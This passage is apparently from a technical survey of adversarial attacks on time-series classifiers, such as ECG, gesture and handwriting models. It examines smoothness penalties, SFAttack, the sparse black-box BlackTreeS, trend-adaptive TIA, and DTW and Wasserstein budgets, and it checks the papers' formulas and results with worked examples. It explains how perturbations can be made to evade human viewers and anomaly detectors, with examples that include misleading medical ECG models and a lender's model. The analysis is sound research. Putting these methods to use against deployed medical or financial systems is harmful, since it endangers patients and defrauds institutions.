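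A perturbation with d_smooth = 0 can be any straight ramp, however steep, and not only a constant as they state, because a ramp's successive differences are also all equal. If d_smooth were the only measure, an attack on the four-point classifier could use the ramp from 1.2 to −1.2 without penalty, and z-normalisation would not remove it.

A second version of the measure adds 0.01 times the squared L2 norm, which penalizes large ramps. For a sawtooth of ±0.1 on a 9,000-point ECG, the smoothness term (the variance) is 0.04, while the squared L2 norm is 90, or 0.9 after weighting. No perturbation of that length can make the smoothness term more than about 4% of the weighted L2 term. If the program used the formula as printed, the combined measure was almost entirely a weak L2 penalty.

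The penalties' different scales may also explain the success rates. Chen and colleagues tested twelve pairs of starting and target class, with the same settings for each measure. The L2 attack succeeded on between 95% and 100% of the recordings for each pair, the smoothness attack on at least 99.72%, and the combined attack on all of them. Smoothness therefore appears not to reduce the success rate here, whereas for SGM it clearly did. But for a ±0.1 sawtooth the L2 penalty is more than two thousand times the smoothness penalty, which leaves the smoothness attack much freer to make large changes. The comparison is fair only if the program searched for a suitable constant c for each measure.

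In the one recording plotted for comparison, the L2 attack added runs of small peaks that a heart could hardly produce. The smoothness attack made gradual changes and stayed closer to the original pattern.

Chen and colleagues also limit frequency directly, for an attacker who injects a signal while the device is recording. ECG devices filter out slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, so the attack sets the perturbation's power in those bands to zero. This also restricts ramps, because the filter removes about 61% of the energy of a straight ramp over a 30-second recording. They then shifted each perturbation in time, filtered it and added it to other recordings of the same class. The lowest success rate for any pair was 97.45%. Because the attack also sets a minimum size for the perturbation, this result shows that the perturbation survives filtering but not that it is hard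 to see.

### Smoothing with Gaussian kernels

Ordinary PGD left square waves in the ECGs that Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked, with flat stretches and abrupt edges that no heart would produce. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, built smoothness into the construction of the perturbation. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

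Their attack searches over a raw sequence θ and adds a smoothed copy of it to the ECG:

x + (1/5) Σᵢ θ ∗ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

Here ∗ is convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a list of s weights that follow a bell curve of width σ and sum to 1. A large σ gives nearly equal weights, while a σ close to zero leaves θ unchanged. Han and colleagues averaged five kernels, with sizes s of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 points and widths σ of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10.

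The attack has two stages. The first runs 20 steps of ordinary PGD with the perturbation limited to ±10 in the recording's units, and its result becomes the starting θ. The second runs 40 more steps on θ, computing the gradient through the smoothing and clipping each value of θ to ±10. Because every smoothed value is an average of values within ±10, the final perturbation also stays within that range.

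Smoothing the perturbation during the search works better than smoothing it afterwards, when smoothing could undo the attack. If θ alternates between +10 and −10, the averaging shrinks it to about ±0.4. It also reduces a one-point spike of 10 to a bump 1.7 high, but leaves a constant θ unchanged. Rapid oscillation therefore does little to raise the loss, so the search moves towards perturbations that still raise it after smoothing.

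Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network with 88% accuracy on the PhysioNet recordings that Chen and colleagues also used. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly. Han and colleagues required the new diagnosis to be "normal" for atrial fibrillation but accepted any wrong diagnosis for the other classes. They give no success rate for plain PGD on the same recordings, so the effect of smoothing on the success rate is unknown.

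Next, they tested whether smooth adversarial examples are isolated. They took one example, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5, smoothed the perturbation again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 results. Adding noise could produce new adversarial examples from 87.6% of the examples they had generated. But the test covers a fairly small neighbourhood, because the kernels reduce the noise to a standard deviation of about 1.5, against a limit of 10.

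Both ECG attacks adapt familiar image methods. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) compares the kernel attack to PGD and Chen and colleagues' attack to Carlini-Wagner. The kernels make every perturbation smooth, whereas a penalty can allow a rough one if it raises the loss enough.

### SFAttack and the low frequencies

Gu and colleagues argue that high-frequency oscillation resembles noise, while people easily notice level shifts and square waves. Their Shapelet-based Frequency-domain Attack (SFAttack) therefore concentrates the perturbation on one part of the series and filters out the perturbation's low frequencies.

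SFAttack chooses a shapelet, a short segment that distinguishes one class from the others. To test a candidate segment, a program finds its closest match in every series and splits the dataset into series with a close match and series without one. It scores the split by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the class. Suppose a dataset has five series of class A and five of class B, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If all five A series and one B series contain a close match, the split leaves an average of 0.39 bits, so the gain is 0.61 bits. SFAttack uses the best shapelet for each class.

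At each step, the attack splits the gradient into the part inside the shapelet and the part outside it, and scales each to length 1. It then multiplies the outside part by 0.1 and adds the two, so about 99% of the sum's squared length falls inside the shapelet. The perturbation is local only in a loose sense, because the shapelet covers half the series in these experiments.

The filter uses a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the perturbation as a sum of T cosine waves. Numbering the points n from 0 to T − 1, the strength of wave k is

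wₖ = dₖ Σₙ rₙ cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2T)

where dₖ is a scaling constant. Wave 0 is a constant, and wave k completes k half-cycles over the series. SFAttack sets the strengths of the lowest quarter of the waves to zero, transforms back and rescales the result to its earlier L2 norm.

For eight points, the filter removes waves 0 and 1, which contain all of the constant's squared size, 99% of the ramp's, 82% of the step's, 13% of the spike's and 3% of the alternating perturbation's. It therefore keeps almost all of what the smoothness measures penalise most and removes what they penalise least.

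Gu and colleagues attacked three classifiers on three UCR datasets: ECG (heartbeats), UWave (hand gestures) and Phoneme (speech sounds). The classifiers were a temporal convolutional network (TCN), InceptionTime and MiniRocket, which feeds the outputs of many fixed filters to a linear classifier. The next table gives success rates for SFAttack and for the best of six other attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and SGM.

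| Dataset and classifier | SFAttack | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| ECG, TCN | 83.47% | 84.63% (PGD) |
| ECG, InceptionTime | 82.60% | 84.09% (PGD) |
| ECG, MiniRocket | 84.57% | 82.45% (SGM) |
| UWave, TCN | 75.61% | 74.37% (one-step L2) |
| UWave, InceptionTime | 75.44% | 76.23% (PGD) |
| UWave, MiniRocket | 74.89% | 73.63% (SGM) |
| Phoneme, TCN | 90.13% | 87.43% (SGM) |
| Phoneme, InceptionTime | 89.54% | 87.13% (PGD) |
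| Phoneme, MiniRocket | 91.69% | 91.47% (PGD) |

SFAttack came first in six of the nine cases. Its average success rate is 83.1% (the paper states 83.7%), compared with 81.3% for PGD. These rates may be inflated, because Gu and colleagues measure success against the true class, so series that the classifier already got wrong can count as successes. They don't report accuracy before the attack. This omission matters most for Phoneme, one of the archive's hardest datasets.

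The ablation, in which they removed one component at a time, covers only ECG with InceptionTime:

| Version | Success rate | Reported L2 size | Low-frequency size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFAttack | 82.60% | 13.25 | 2.41 |
| Random segments in place of shapelets | 81.93% | 15.28 | 3.10 |
| No frequency filter | 82.46% | 14.67 | 5.39 |
| No similarity-based loss | 80.18% | 13.40 | 2.42 |

Shapelets made little difference to the success rate, and the filter made almost none. But the filter is meant to reduce the size of the perturbation's low-frequency component, and it more than halved it.

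Replacing the similarity-based loss changes success by 2.4 points, more than shapelets (0.7 points) or the filter (0.1), but this effect is also the hardest to explain. The loss targets the class of the most similar series from another class, and because this dataset has only two classes, the target is always the other class. Raising that class's probability lowers the true class's probability by the same amount, so the loss's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy. SFAttack discards the gradient's length, so if cross-entropy was the replacement, the two versions should take identical steps. The gap probably comes from some other difference between the runs.

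### What the L2 figures measure

SFAttack's main reported result is an L2 perturbation size about 17.4% smaller than that of the other attacks. Its nine reported sizes add up to 17.3% less than the smallest sizes from any other attack in the same nine cases, so the percentage is consistent with the published numbers, but those numbers are inconsistent with the method.

Gu and colleagues state an L2 limit of 0.25 for every attack but report L2 sizes from 4.59 to 24.12. Treating 0.25 as a limit on each point doesn't explain the discrepancy. They report an L2 size of 15.82 for FGSM on ECG with the TCN, which would require moving about 4,000 points by 0.25 each. The archive's two-class ECG datasets have at most 136 points per series, so a limit of 0.25 per point would allow an L2 size of at most 2.9.

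FGSM moves every point by the same amount, so at a fixed budget its L2 norm should be the same for every classifier, but the reported value on ECG is 15.82 for the TCN and 17.91 for InceptionTime. SFAttack's filter should also leave nothing below its cutoff, yet its values in the low-frequency column run from 0.62 to 3.09. The paper may define "low" differently for the measurement than for the filter.

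The L2 figures may combine many series, or the experiments may have used an undocumented scale. Either way, the figures are not L2 norms of single perturbations under the stated budget. The 17.4% could still be a valid relative difference if the figures for every attack were calculated the same way, but it doesn't show that any individual perturbation was small. If all the attacks had used up a common L2 budget, their L2 figures would be the same.

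The printed algorithm can't settle the matter because it contains errors. Its formula for the most similar series selects the least similar one, and its update lowers the probability of the class it is supposed to raise. If the code produced these success rates, it must differ from the printed algorithm. The paper also doesn't explain how the gradient attacks handled MiniRocket, whose features are proportions of positive filter outputs and have zero gradient almost everywhere.

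### The four theorems

Gu and colleagues support the design with four theorems. Their central claim is that perturbing the shapelet always raises the loss more than perturbing the rest of the series with the same L2 norm. For a small perturbation with L2 norm ε, the largest possible rise is ε times the L2 norm of the loss gradient over the perturbed part. The claim therefore holds only when the gradient has a larger norm over the shapelet than over the rest of the series.

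The shapelet may not be where the classifier is most sensitive, because the search for shapelets uses the data, while the gradient depends on what the classifier learned. Suppose the first two points and the last two points of a four-point series both separate the classes perfectly, and the search selects the last two. If a linear classifier's weights there are 0.5 and 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.10 can lower the score by at most 0.071. If its weights on the first two points, outside the shapelet, are 1 and −2, a perturbation of the same length there can lower the score by up to 0.224, about three times as much.

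The published proof starts by assuming that the true class has a higher probability after the shapelet attack than after the other attack. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the assumption implies that the shapelet attack does less damage, which is the opposite of the theorem. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.6 after the shapelet attack and 0.5 after the other, the losses are 0.51 and 0.69. The remaining evidence is the ablation, in which shapelets beat random segments by 0.7 points on one dataset with one classifier.

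Another theorem states that once the attacker has chosen a segment, the best small L2 perturbation of it follows the gradient there. This is correct, but it holds equally for any segment.

The other two compare an L2 gradient step with an FGSM step of the same L2 size. The L2 step raises the linearised loss at least as much, since the gradient is the direction that increases it most for a given L2 norm.

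The claim that the L2 step contains less low-frequency change than FGSM is false in general. The proof measures low-frequency change by the absolute value of the perturbation's sum, and it holds only when the gradient never changes sign. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1), FGSM's changes cancel to a sum of zero, while an L2 step of length 0.10 has a sum of 0.089. On a real gradient, either method may produce the larger offset.

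### Which changes people are likely to notice

Both sides object to square waves in the perturbation. Han and colleagues removed them by smoothing, and *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) similarly states that high-frequency noise looks to experts like non-biological jitter. Gu and colleagues removed them by taking out the low frequencies. A square wave contains both high and low frequencies, because its sharp edges need high frequencies and its flat levels are mostly low-frequency.

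In the eight-point step, averaging each point with its two neighbours reduces the jump from 0.20 to 0.067 and leaves the two levels in place. Removing the lowest quarter of the frequencies flattens the levels but keeps a jump of 0.15. Rescaling to the original L2 norm, as SFAttack does, then enlarges the jump to 0.35. On a smooth curve, this larger jump is likely to be more noticeable than the original step.

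The roughness of the original series therefore strongly affects how visible a perturbation is. A 470-point sine wave with five periods and a standard deviation of 1 has an average squared second difference of about 0.00002, and adding a sawtooth of ±0.1 raises it to 0.16. In a series dominated by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is 0.54, and the same sawtooth raises it only to 0.70. A viewer would probably see the sawtooth at once on the sine wave but might miss it in the noise. Similarly, slow drift is easier to hide in a series that already drifts.

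This supports using smooth perturbations on spectrographs and clean heartbeat traces, and makes the strongest case for high-frequency ones on noisy recordings. But it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because both sides use ECGs, and Gu and colleagues illustrate their method on one. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by varying the roughness of the original signal while keeping the size of the perturbation fixed.

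Viewing conditions probably matter too. A person may notice that the level has shifted if they can compare the altered trace with the original, but they can spot jitter without that reference. Chen and colleagues tested people and found that smooth perturbations were harder to notice than those of an L2 attack. Han and colleagues found the same in a comparison with PGD. Gu and colleagues report no test with people.

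Each group largely evaluates its method by the quantity it optimises. Pialla and colleagues penalise differences between neighbouring points and rank attacks by second differences, while Gu and colleagues filter out low frequencies and report the size of the low-frequency part. The two measures rank the eight-point examples in nearly opposite orders. For example, a slow wave scores well on second differences and badly on low-frequency size, whether or not it is visible.

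The only published comparison that includes both SGM and SFAttack doesn't resolve this. For ECG with the TCN, Gu and colleagues report that the SGM perturbations have an L2 size of 14.25 and a low-frequency size of 5.02, so the low frequencies hold about 12% of the squared L2 size. Random noise would have about 25% in the lowest quarter of the frequencies, and a smooth perturbation should have nearly 100% there. If the measurement used the filter's cutoff, the SGM perturbations in that experiment were not smooth.

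## Restricting the perturbation to a few time steps

Clipping and size penalties let an attack alter every point of a series slightly. An L0 limit instead lets it change at most k points and leaves the rest unchanged. On a 9,000-point ECG with k = 100, almost 99% of the readings would be genuine, and anyone examining a stretch without a changed point would see no sign of tampering.

An attack that changes fewer points has to move each one further. In the coffee example, the loss was equally sensitive to all 286 points. To match the effect of moving every point by 0.1 standard deviations, an attacker limited to ten points must move each by 2.9, which increases the perturbation's L2 norm from 1.7 to 9.0. Real gradients are less even, so a sparse attack depends on finding the few points where a small change has a large effect.

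PGD needs only a different projection to respect an L0 limit. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) keep the k largest changes and reset the rest to zero. With k = 1, the perturbation (−0.05, 0.20, −0.02, 0.01) becomes (0, 0.20, 0, 0). If each change is also capped at 0.10, the result is (0, 0.10, 0, 0).

### One pixel and one heartbeat sample

A single changed point can be much easier to see in a time series than in an image. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel of a photograph by 37.72% to attack an image classifier, and the altered pixel is hard to find. The same change to one point of a heartbeat series from the ECG200 dataset produces an obvious spike. If the percentage refers to the range of values, the change on a z-normalised trace running from −2 to 2 is 1.5 standard deviations, fifteen times the usual clipping budget.

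Part of the difference is the number of values, since a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and an ECG200 series has 96 points. Changing one value in a series also puts a kink in the plotted line. Gu and colleagues, whose SFAttack concentrates its changes on shapelets, compare changing one point of a series to changing a whole line of an image.

Wang and colleagues call their comparison a toy case, and a changed pixel can be easy to see. In one of Croce and Hein's pictures, an L0 attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, but the changed pixels stand out because their colours clash with their surroundings. The number of changed points is therefore a poor measure of visibility even for images.

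### BlackTreeS

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed BlackTreeS, an L0-limited attack for attackers who can see only a model's output scores. In one of their examples, a loan applicant manipulates recent transactions to get a lender's model to approve the loan. The attack also has to evade an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary series, which flags any series it reproduces badly.

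Ding and colleagues argue that natural series occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible sequences, and that a perturbation with a large L2 norm is likely to move a series out of it. On the UWave gesture data, they found that the L2 norm had to stay below 0.08 to avoid detection by the autoencoder. Adding an L2 constraint to an ordinary attack lowered its success rate from 48.7% to 18.5%. They therefore perturb fewer points, which allows a larger change at each one for the same L2 norm.

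However, they overstate the gain. They calculate that perturbing a fiftieth of the positions raises the average change from 0.0001 to 0.005, but they divide the L2 norm by the number of values instead of by the square root of that number. A UWave series has 945 values (315 time steps in three channels), so the average change rises from about 0.0026 to 0.018, a sevenfold increase instead of a fiftyfold one.

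An attacker who knew the gradient would gain nothing from the L0 limit under a fixed L2 budget, because the best small step follows the whole gradient. Ding and colleagues accept that an L2 penalty should in theory find the important positions by itself, but they impose the L0 limit because black-box gradient estimates are too inaccurate for that to work in practice. Their experiments set ε to 0.3, and a single change of that size has almost four times the L2 norm they say evades detection.

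BlackTreeS finds influential time steps by a tree search:

1. Split the series into four regions. Add a small amount η to every value in one region, query the model and record how much its score changes. Do the same for the other regions.
2. Keep the K regions with the largest effects, split each into four and test again. Continue until each region is a single time step.
3. At the K steps found, test each value separately to estimate its gradient, then update the series.
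4. If the model does not yet predict the target class, search for K more steps.

The experiments use K = 20 and allow at most 100 changed steps. For a UWave series, the search in the first two stages takes roughly 170 queries, compared with 315 for testing every time step.

Testing whole regions can miss influential points whose effects cancel. In the four-point classifier with weights 1, −2, 0.5 and 0.5, raising both points in the first half by η changes the score by −η, and raising both in the second half changes it by +η. These changes are equal in size, although the first half contains the most influential point, the one with weight −2. On UWave, the regional test identified the 50 most influential positions with 81% to 88% accuracy across three classifiers, compared with 92% to 96% when Ding and colleagues tested each position separately.

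The table compares BlackTreeS with AutoZOOM, an image attack that estimates gradients by perturbing the whole input. An attack succeeds if the classifier predicts the chosen target class. BiRNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, CNN and TCN are convolutional, and DynamicConv is a self-attention model.

| Classifier | BlackTreeS success | BlackTreeS detected | AutoZOOM success | AutoZOOM detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
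| BiRNN | 26.1% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 90.9% |
| LSTM | 27.3% | 6.8% | 19.3% | 90.9% |
| CNN | 100.0% | 5.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TCN | 60.2% | 21.6% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| DynamicConv | 73.9% | 28.4% | 67.1% | 96.6% |

These percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 88 test series, so the detection rates appear to include failed attacks. Even if every series that the autoencoder flagged was a successful attack, BlackTreeS fooled the classifier undetected on 43% of series, averaged over the five classifiers. AutoZOOM did so on at most 8%.

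The white-box comparison is less convincing because the PGD attack was probably badly configured. It used the CNN's true gradients but reached the target class on only 58.0% of series, while two black-box attacks other than BlackTreeS reached it on at least 98.9%.

BlackTreeS succeeded on 70.3% of series in the Climate dataset and 93.8% in Eye, with detection rates of 21.0% and 22.0%. When Ding and colleagues changed the same number of time steps but chose them at random, success fell to 50.3% and 82.3%, and detection rose to 55.0% and 53.5%. Changing few steps was therefore not enough to avoid detection. Ding and colleagues do not report how many steps the attack typically changed, but the cap of 100 steps is about a third of a UWave series and half of a Climate or Eye series, so the perturbations may not have been very sparse.

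*Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification* (2024) presents an attack that also uses only output scores, but searches only perturbations that move every point by exactly ε. It reports success rates of up to 100%, which suggests that a black-box attacker needs an L0 limit more to hide the perturbation than to make the attack succeed.

### Limits that follow the local trend

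Capping the change at each point can prevent the largest spikes. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) combines such a cap with sparsity across channels, so that the attacker alters only a few related series and avoids outlier detection. But a change that is hard to see in a busy stretch may be obvious in a flat one. For images, Croce and Hein address this problem by making the cap depend on how much the image varies around each pixel. In their example, changing 2.7% of the pixels was clearly visible with a uniform cap and almost invisible with the local one. The local cap also lowered the attack's success rate, to between 50% and 70% on standard models.

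Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, apply a similar idea to time series in their trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA). *Information Sciences* received the manuscript in November 2021 and published it in April 2025, which may explain why they mainly compare TIA with FGSM and BIM, and not with SGM or BlackTreeS.

The limit at time step t is

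εₜ = ε · σₜ / σₘₐₓ

where σₜ measures how much the original series varies in a window of five points, and σₘₐₓ is the largest such value in the series. Suppose the most variable window contains 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a quiet window contains 0, 0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the steep window keeps the full limit of 0.1, while the limit in the quiet window is 0.003.

Allowing larger changes on a steep slope makes sense visually. Where the series rises by 0.25 per step, adding 0.1 to each value looks like shifting the curve sideways by less than half a step. But σₜ can be the same for a smooth slope and a noisy stretch, even though a jagged perturbation would be more visible on the slope. The limit is also relative, so even in a very smooth series the most variable window gets the full ε.

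TIA enforces these limits with a penalty that applies only once the classifier's prediction is wrong. Kim and colleagues say the penalty discourages changes larger than εₜ, but their printed formula penalises the absolute difference between the size of the change and εₜ, so it would also discourage smaller changes, including no change at all.

The other half of TIA chooses where to make the changes. It adds up the gradient over each window of five points and perturbs only windows whose sum exceeds a threshold. If the attack is still failing after half its steps, it gradually lowers the threshold to admit more windows. As with the regional test in BlackTreeS, gradients of opposite sign cancel within a window. This may help hide the perturbation, because the selected windows tend to be those where the gradient keeps the same sign, and a signed step there produces a level bump instead of a sawtooth.

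Kim and colleagues tested TIA on 55 UCR datasets with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM, using ε = 0.1. The detector classifies each series by how irregular its short patterns are and how far it departs from local trends. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Detection, fully connected | Detection, CNN | Detection, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88% | 87% | 85% |
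| BIM | 87% | 81% | 78% |
| BIM with trend penalty | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| BIM with interval selection | 64% | 65% | 63% |
| TIA (both) | 62% | 64% | 61% |

Choosing intervals accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the trend penalty lowers detection by only one or two percentage points. Kim and colleagues report that TIA fooled the classifiers about as often as BIM did. When they kept BIM's changes at the same number of random time steps, the success rate was lower on every dataset. With the detector screening the CNN's input, the average success rate was 52.9% for TIA, 16.2% for BIM and 6.2% for FGSM.

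### Scattered points and short intervals

Kim and colleagues also tried SparseFool, an image attack that tries to change as few points as possible but doesn't limit the size of each change. On one series of 128 points, SparseFool changed four points and TIA changed five. The detector caught SparseFool's version but not TIA's. Across five datasets, detection averaged 89% for SparseFool, 92% for BIM and 62% for TIA. The comparison with SparseFool doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the changes together, because SparseFool could also make much larger changes.

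Raising five adjacent points by 0.1 and raising five isolated points by the same amount both produce a perturbation with an L0 of 5, an L2 norm of 0.22 and a largest change of 0.1. But the perturbation's sum of squared second differences, which measures sharp bends, is 0.04 for the adjacent points and 0.30 for the isolated ones, because the adjacent points form one low bump with two edges, while each isolated point makes its own spike. Alternating the signs of the adjacent changes would produce a short sawtooth and lose this smoothness.

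Counting changed points can also make a small edit look large. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* describes an attack that deletes a point from a pen's recorded path and inserts another halfway between two neighbouring points elsewhere. If it inserts a point after the 10th and deletes the original 30th, up to twenty positions in the sequence change, although the drawn letter hardly does.

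Sparse changes can be easier for a program to detect than dense ones. In a forecasting experiment, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) compared an attack on 40% of the time steps with an attack on all of them that had a similar effect on the forecast. A detector that compares shorter samples drawn from the same series missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks and 1.9% of the dense ones. The paper attributes the difference to the sparse attack's larger change at each altered step, which makes the samples less alike.

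A local change is likely to be less noticeable than a faint change throughout the series when the classifier is very sensitive to a short stretch that already varies. On the Wafer dataset, TIA reduced the detector's accuracy against the fully connected network from 100% to 50%. On PigArtPressure and Rock, TIA had little room to reduce it, because the detector's accuracy against BIM was already between 50% and 53%. On those two datasets, a faint change throughout the series can go undetected, at least by this detector.

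When the classifier's sensitivity is spread evenly, as in the coffee example, a short interval is a poor choice. Changing the class by perturbing only five adjacent points would require moving each by 3.8 standard deviations, while perturbing the whole curve requires only 0.07 per point. The gradient at those five points would have to be 38 times as large for them to change the class within a limit of 0.1.

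## Measures of closeness other than point-by-point norms

Moving a pulse by one time step turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The two series have the same shape, but the L2 distance between them is 1.41 and the L∞ distance is 1, which is ten times the usual budget. Both norms compare values only at the same time step, so a one-step delay counts as two large changes.

Two other distances take timing into account. Dynamic time warping (DTW) gives 0 for the shifted pulse, and the Wasserstein distance gives 1. The table compares the measures on several changes to the same pulse.

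| Change to the pulse | L2 | L∞ | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move it one step later | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move it two steps later | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stretch it over two steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Add a sawtooth (+0.1, −0.1, and so on) | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Add 0.1 to the first three points, subtract 0.1 from the last three | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

### Dynamic time warping

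DTW matches every point of one series to at least one point of the other, keeping both in order, and adds up the differences between matched values. The distance is the total for the cheapest matching. A program finds it by filling in a table, one cell at a time:

M(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{M(i−1, j), M(i, j−1), M(i−1, j−1)}

Each cell holds the total distance for the best matching of the first i points of x with the first j points of y. In the table for the shifted pulse, the rows correspond to points in the original series and the columns to points in the shifted one.

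| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom right cell holds the distance. A path of zeros leads to it because the original's second zero can match two zeros in the shifted series, which lets the pulses line up.

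In 2022, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa proposed measuring an attack's distortion with dynamic time warping (DTW) instead of Euclidean distance. As Wang, Du and colleagues summarise the argument, if a norm-bounded perturbation changes the true class of a series, training on the perturbed series with its old label would also mislead any model.

A DTW bound is looser than the corresponding L1 bound. Matching each point to the point at the same time step gives a total difference equal to the L1 norm of the perturbation. DTW uses the matching with the smallest total, so the DTW distance can't exceed the L1 norm. Every perturbation within an L1 bound of ε therefore also meets a DTW bound of ε, and the DTW bound admits delays and stretches as well.

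This makes the attacker's search harder. The table has T² cells, which is 9,216 for a 96-point heartbeat but 81 million for a 9,000-point ECG, and the best matching may change at every gradient step. The distance also has kinks where its gradient doesn't exist. Between (0, 1) and (0, v, 1), the DTW distance is v if v is below 0.5 and 1 − v if it is above, because the middle point switches its match from the 0 to the 1. An attacker can avoid both problems by fixing one matching in advance. The distance under this matching is easy to differentiate almost everywhere and never falls below the DTW distance, so keeping it within ε keeps the DTW distance within ε too. However, fixing the matching leaves a smaller set of perturbations to search.

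DTW can also be insensitive to the feature that defines the class. The DTW distance between the regular pulses in (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the irregular pulses in (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) is 0. Irregular spacing between beats is a main sign of atrial fibrillation, so an attacker with a DTW budget could turn a normal rhythm into something close to a real case of the disease. A cap on the number of steps between matched points limits this and shortens the calculation. With a cap of 50 steps, the long ECG needs about 0.9 million cells instead of 81 million.

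### Editing the timing of handwriting

An attacker can also change the timing directly. AITE, the attack on pen paths in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, does this by repeatedly inserting one point and deleting another. On the pulse, inserting a zero near the start and deleting one near the end produces the one-step shift. On a pen path, AITE inserts a midpoint, which leaves the drawn line unchanged.

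AITE chooses where to edit using Grad-CAM, which scores how much each time step supports the predicted class. Each round deletes the point with the highest score and inserts one where the scores are lowest, so the number of points stays constant. It never deletes an endpoint. The attack stops when the classifier predicts the wrong class or the rounds run out. For some characters, one round is enough to cause a misclassification.

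The experiments cover digits and letters from the Unipen collection, resampled to 50 points each, and 3,755 Chinese characters from the CASIA collection. AITE computes its edits using one convolutional network. In a one-shot transfer test, the edited character is then submitted once to a network the attacker has never seen. The table gives accuracy after AITE and two noise attacks.

| Test | No attack | AITE | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
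|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, attacked network | 98.9% | 25.5% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| Digits, unseen transformer | 98.2% | 68.8% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Chinese, attacked network | 95.0% | 29.2% | 53.5% | 0.7% |
| Chinese, unseen transformer | 96.3% | 47.9% | 90.4% | 93.0% |

Carlini-Wagner is far stronger than AITE against the network used to compute the perturbations, but it hardly affects the transformer, to which AITE's edits transfer much better. The best noise attack on the digits, which smooths the gradient over time, still left the transformer with 83.3% accuracy.

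These comparisons don't hold the size of the change equal, and AITE alters the drawing. When a deleted point lies at a corner, the line between its neighbours cuts the corner off. The paper measures the structural similarity between small pictures of each character before and after the attack, with a score of 1 for identical pictures. AITE scores between 0.75 and 0.81 on the three Unipen sets. Choosing the edits by the size of the gradient raises the scores to about 0.85, because the deletions spread out instead of clustering, but it leaves the attacked network with 64.6% accuracy on digits.

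Clustered deletions could also turn the character into a different one. Under AITE, the network tends to classify a 9 as a 1 or a 7, and a 9 that has lost enough of its loop may look like either digit. The paper leaves a test with human readers to future work.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats a series as piles of earth, one per time step, and measures the work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Moving one unit of earth by one step costs 1. In one dimension there is a simple formula:

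W(u, v) = Σᵢ |Uᵢ − Vᵢ|

where Uᵢ is the sum of the first i values of u, and Vᵢ is the same for v. For the pulse, the running totals are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). They differ by 1 at a single step, so the distance is 1. Unlike DTW, this distance grows as the pulse moves further.

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, used it to limit an attack on ECG classifiers. Each iteration of their Wasserstein PGD has three parts:

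1. Take a gradient step that raises the loss.
2. Clip every value to within an L∞ limit of the original.
3. While the Wasserstein distance exceeds its budget, adjust the series in the direction that reduces this distance.

The third part usually ends at a series inside the Wasserstein ball that isn't the nearest one. The clipping gives it a better starting point. Wang, Xiong and Lou call the added limit Euclidean, but in their experiments it is ordinary L∞ clipping. In one example, two adversarial heartbeats both have a Wasserstein distance of 0.99 from the original, but the one made with clipping follows the original more closely.

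The earth mover's distance requires both series to have non-negative values and the same total. ECG readings are often negative. Z-normalised series all sum to zero, so their totals match, but some of their values must be negative. The paper gives no rule for converting a series with negative values into mass.

If a program simply applies the formula anyway, the original series drops out of it. Uᵢ − Vᵢ is then just minus the running total of the perturbation, and the distance becomes

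Σᵢ |r₁ + … + rᵢ|

which is another norm of r, and one that favours sawtooths. On a 96-point heartbeat, a sawtooth of ±0.1 has a distance of 4.8, because each rise cancels the fall after it. Raising the first half by 0.1 and lowering the second half by 0.1 gives 230.4, although the L2 and L∞ norms are the same. A limit meant to make perturbations look natural would then push the attack towards the jagged noise that smoothness penalties try to remove.

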